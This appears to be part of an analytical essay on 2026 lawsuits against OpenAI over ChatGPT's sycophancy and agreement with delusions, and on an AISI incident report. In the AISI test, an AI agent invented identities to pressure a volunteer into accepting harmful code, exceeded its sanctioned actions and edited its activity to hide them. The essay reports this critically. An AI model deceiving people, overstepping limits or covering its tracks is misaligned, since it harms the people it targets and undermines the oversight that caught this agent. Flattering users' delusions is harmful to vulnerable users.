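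On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it was giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging delusions, and assisting or failing to discourage violence and suicide. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states also allege harm to critical thinking, and they cite ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was trying to make users dependent.

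OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT, including parental controls and reminders to take breaks. It said that no system can be perfect, but that it would keep adding safeguards with the help of experts. It also wants to work with states on industry-wide policies. Levy (2026) reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that the company told the Associated Press teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average. Even with an average that low, a few teenagers could be spending many hours a day on it, and the lawsuits are mainly about those few.

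*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) predicts that OpenAI will also argue that the people harmed were in crisis before they used ChatGPT, and that the US Constitution protects the chatbot's output as speech.

The states share lawyers, and large parts of their complaints are identical, so the eight lawsuits are not independent pieces of evidence. Iowa's petition also cites earlier lawsuits by parents (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*), so some allegations appear more than once.

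The states are suing mainly under consumer protection laws, so their case depends largely on whether OpenAI told the truth about its product. If they win, a court will have found that the company misled customers about ChatGPT's safety. The court could find this without anyone proving that ChatGPT made a particular person delusional.

### Why the delusion cases don't settle the cause

Many users of a popular chatbot will become mentally ill whether or not it contributes. Suppose that 20 in every 100,000 people develop psychosis for the first time each year and that chatbots don't affect this rate. A chatbot with 500 million users would then have 100,000 users who developed psychosis each year, and some of them would probably discuss their delusions with it. If the chatbot raised the rate by a tenth, there would be 10,000 more cases, but nobody could tell from one person's story whether the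 chatbot had caused that person's psychosis.

To find out, researchers would have to compare heavy users with similar people who rarely use chatbots. They would also have to establish whether the illness or the heavy use came first, because people who are becoming ill may withdraw from others and turn to a chatbot. The 19-year-old's chatbot use increased after his illness began.

There is reasonably good evidence that chatbots sometimes agree with delusions, and Sharma and colleagues also found this in ordinary conversations with Claude. Researchers have not established how often this makes an illness worse, or whether it ever starts one. As far as anyone has shown, this agreement comes from a chatbot's sycophancy combined with what the user tells it. The states allege, but have not proved, that OpenAI designed ChatGPT this way to keep people using it.

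Of all the incidents, those involving delusions come closest to epistemic corruption in individuals, because a person with a delusion may interpret every new event as support for it and stop trusting the relatives and doctors who could correct him. But these incidents involve a small number of people in acute trouble and provide little evidence about how everyone else reasons. Florida made the much broader claim that ChatGPT's users "have lost critical thinking skills" when it sued OpenAI in June 2026, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). If true, that would be epistemic corruption on a large scale, but nobody has tested the claim directly.

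### Agents that deceived people to finish a test

In July 2026, AI agents (models that can use tools and take many steps without supervision) deceived people to solve a cybersecurity challenge that AISI had set them on a simulated network. To test the limits of their abilities, AISI had given them internet access and switched off some of their developers' safety filters.

According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), one AI agent tried to get harmful code into a real software project that anyone can use. It invented several online identities and used them to press one of the project's volunteers to approve the code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The volunteer refused to approve the code. AISI noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and shut down all the tests within an hour. It has found no resulting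 real-world harm.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone or forbidden it to do so. AISI concludes that the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the puzzle by permitted means. The mistake is only part of the explanation, because agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed.

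| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Nine of 43 runs is about 21%, but this is not the rate at which Mythos 5 deceives people. Some of the actions did not involve deceiving a person, and most came from one sustained effort by a single agent. The runs also influenced one another, because that agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. All the runs attempted the same kind of very hard task, under conditions the public never gets. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

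The incident seems unlikely to have been a stunt to show off the developers' models, though Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators wondered whether it was. AISI is a government body that was reporting a failure in its own monitoring, and GitHub, which hosts the project, confirmed that some of the actions had broken its rules.

A more serious doubt is whether the agent knew the people were real, and AISI's evidence on this is mixed. Its behaviour was deceptive under Park and colleagues' test either way. But if it thought the volunteer was part of the simulation, its lies were more like CICERO's in a board game, and are weaker evidence of how it would treat people it knew were real.

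The incident fits neither risk. The agent was trying to complete the task AISI had set, not to gain lasting power, and AISI did not find that any agent had tried to break out of the test environment or attack its systems. The incident did not affect public reasoning either, since the agent targeted only a few people. But it supports one step in the argument about takeover, that a capable system may deceive people because deception helps it reach its goal, even if nobody trained or told it to.

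The volunteer, much like the engineer who reads a model's test report, was the one person whose approval the AI needed. This volunteer was careful, but AISI warns that in several cases only human vigilance kept the agents from succeeding.
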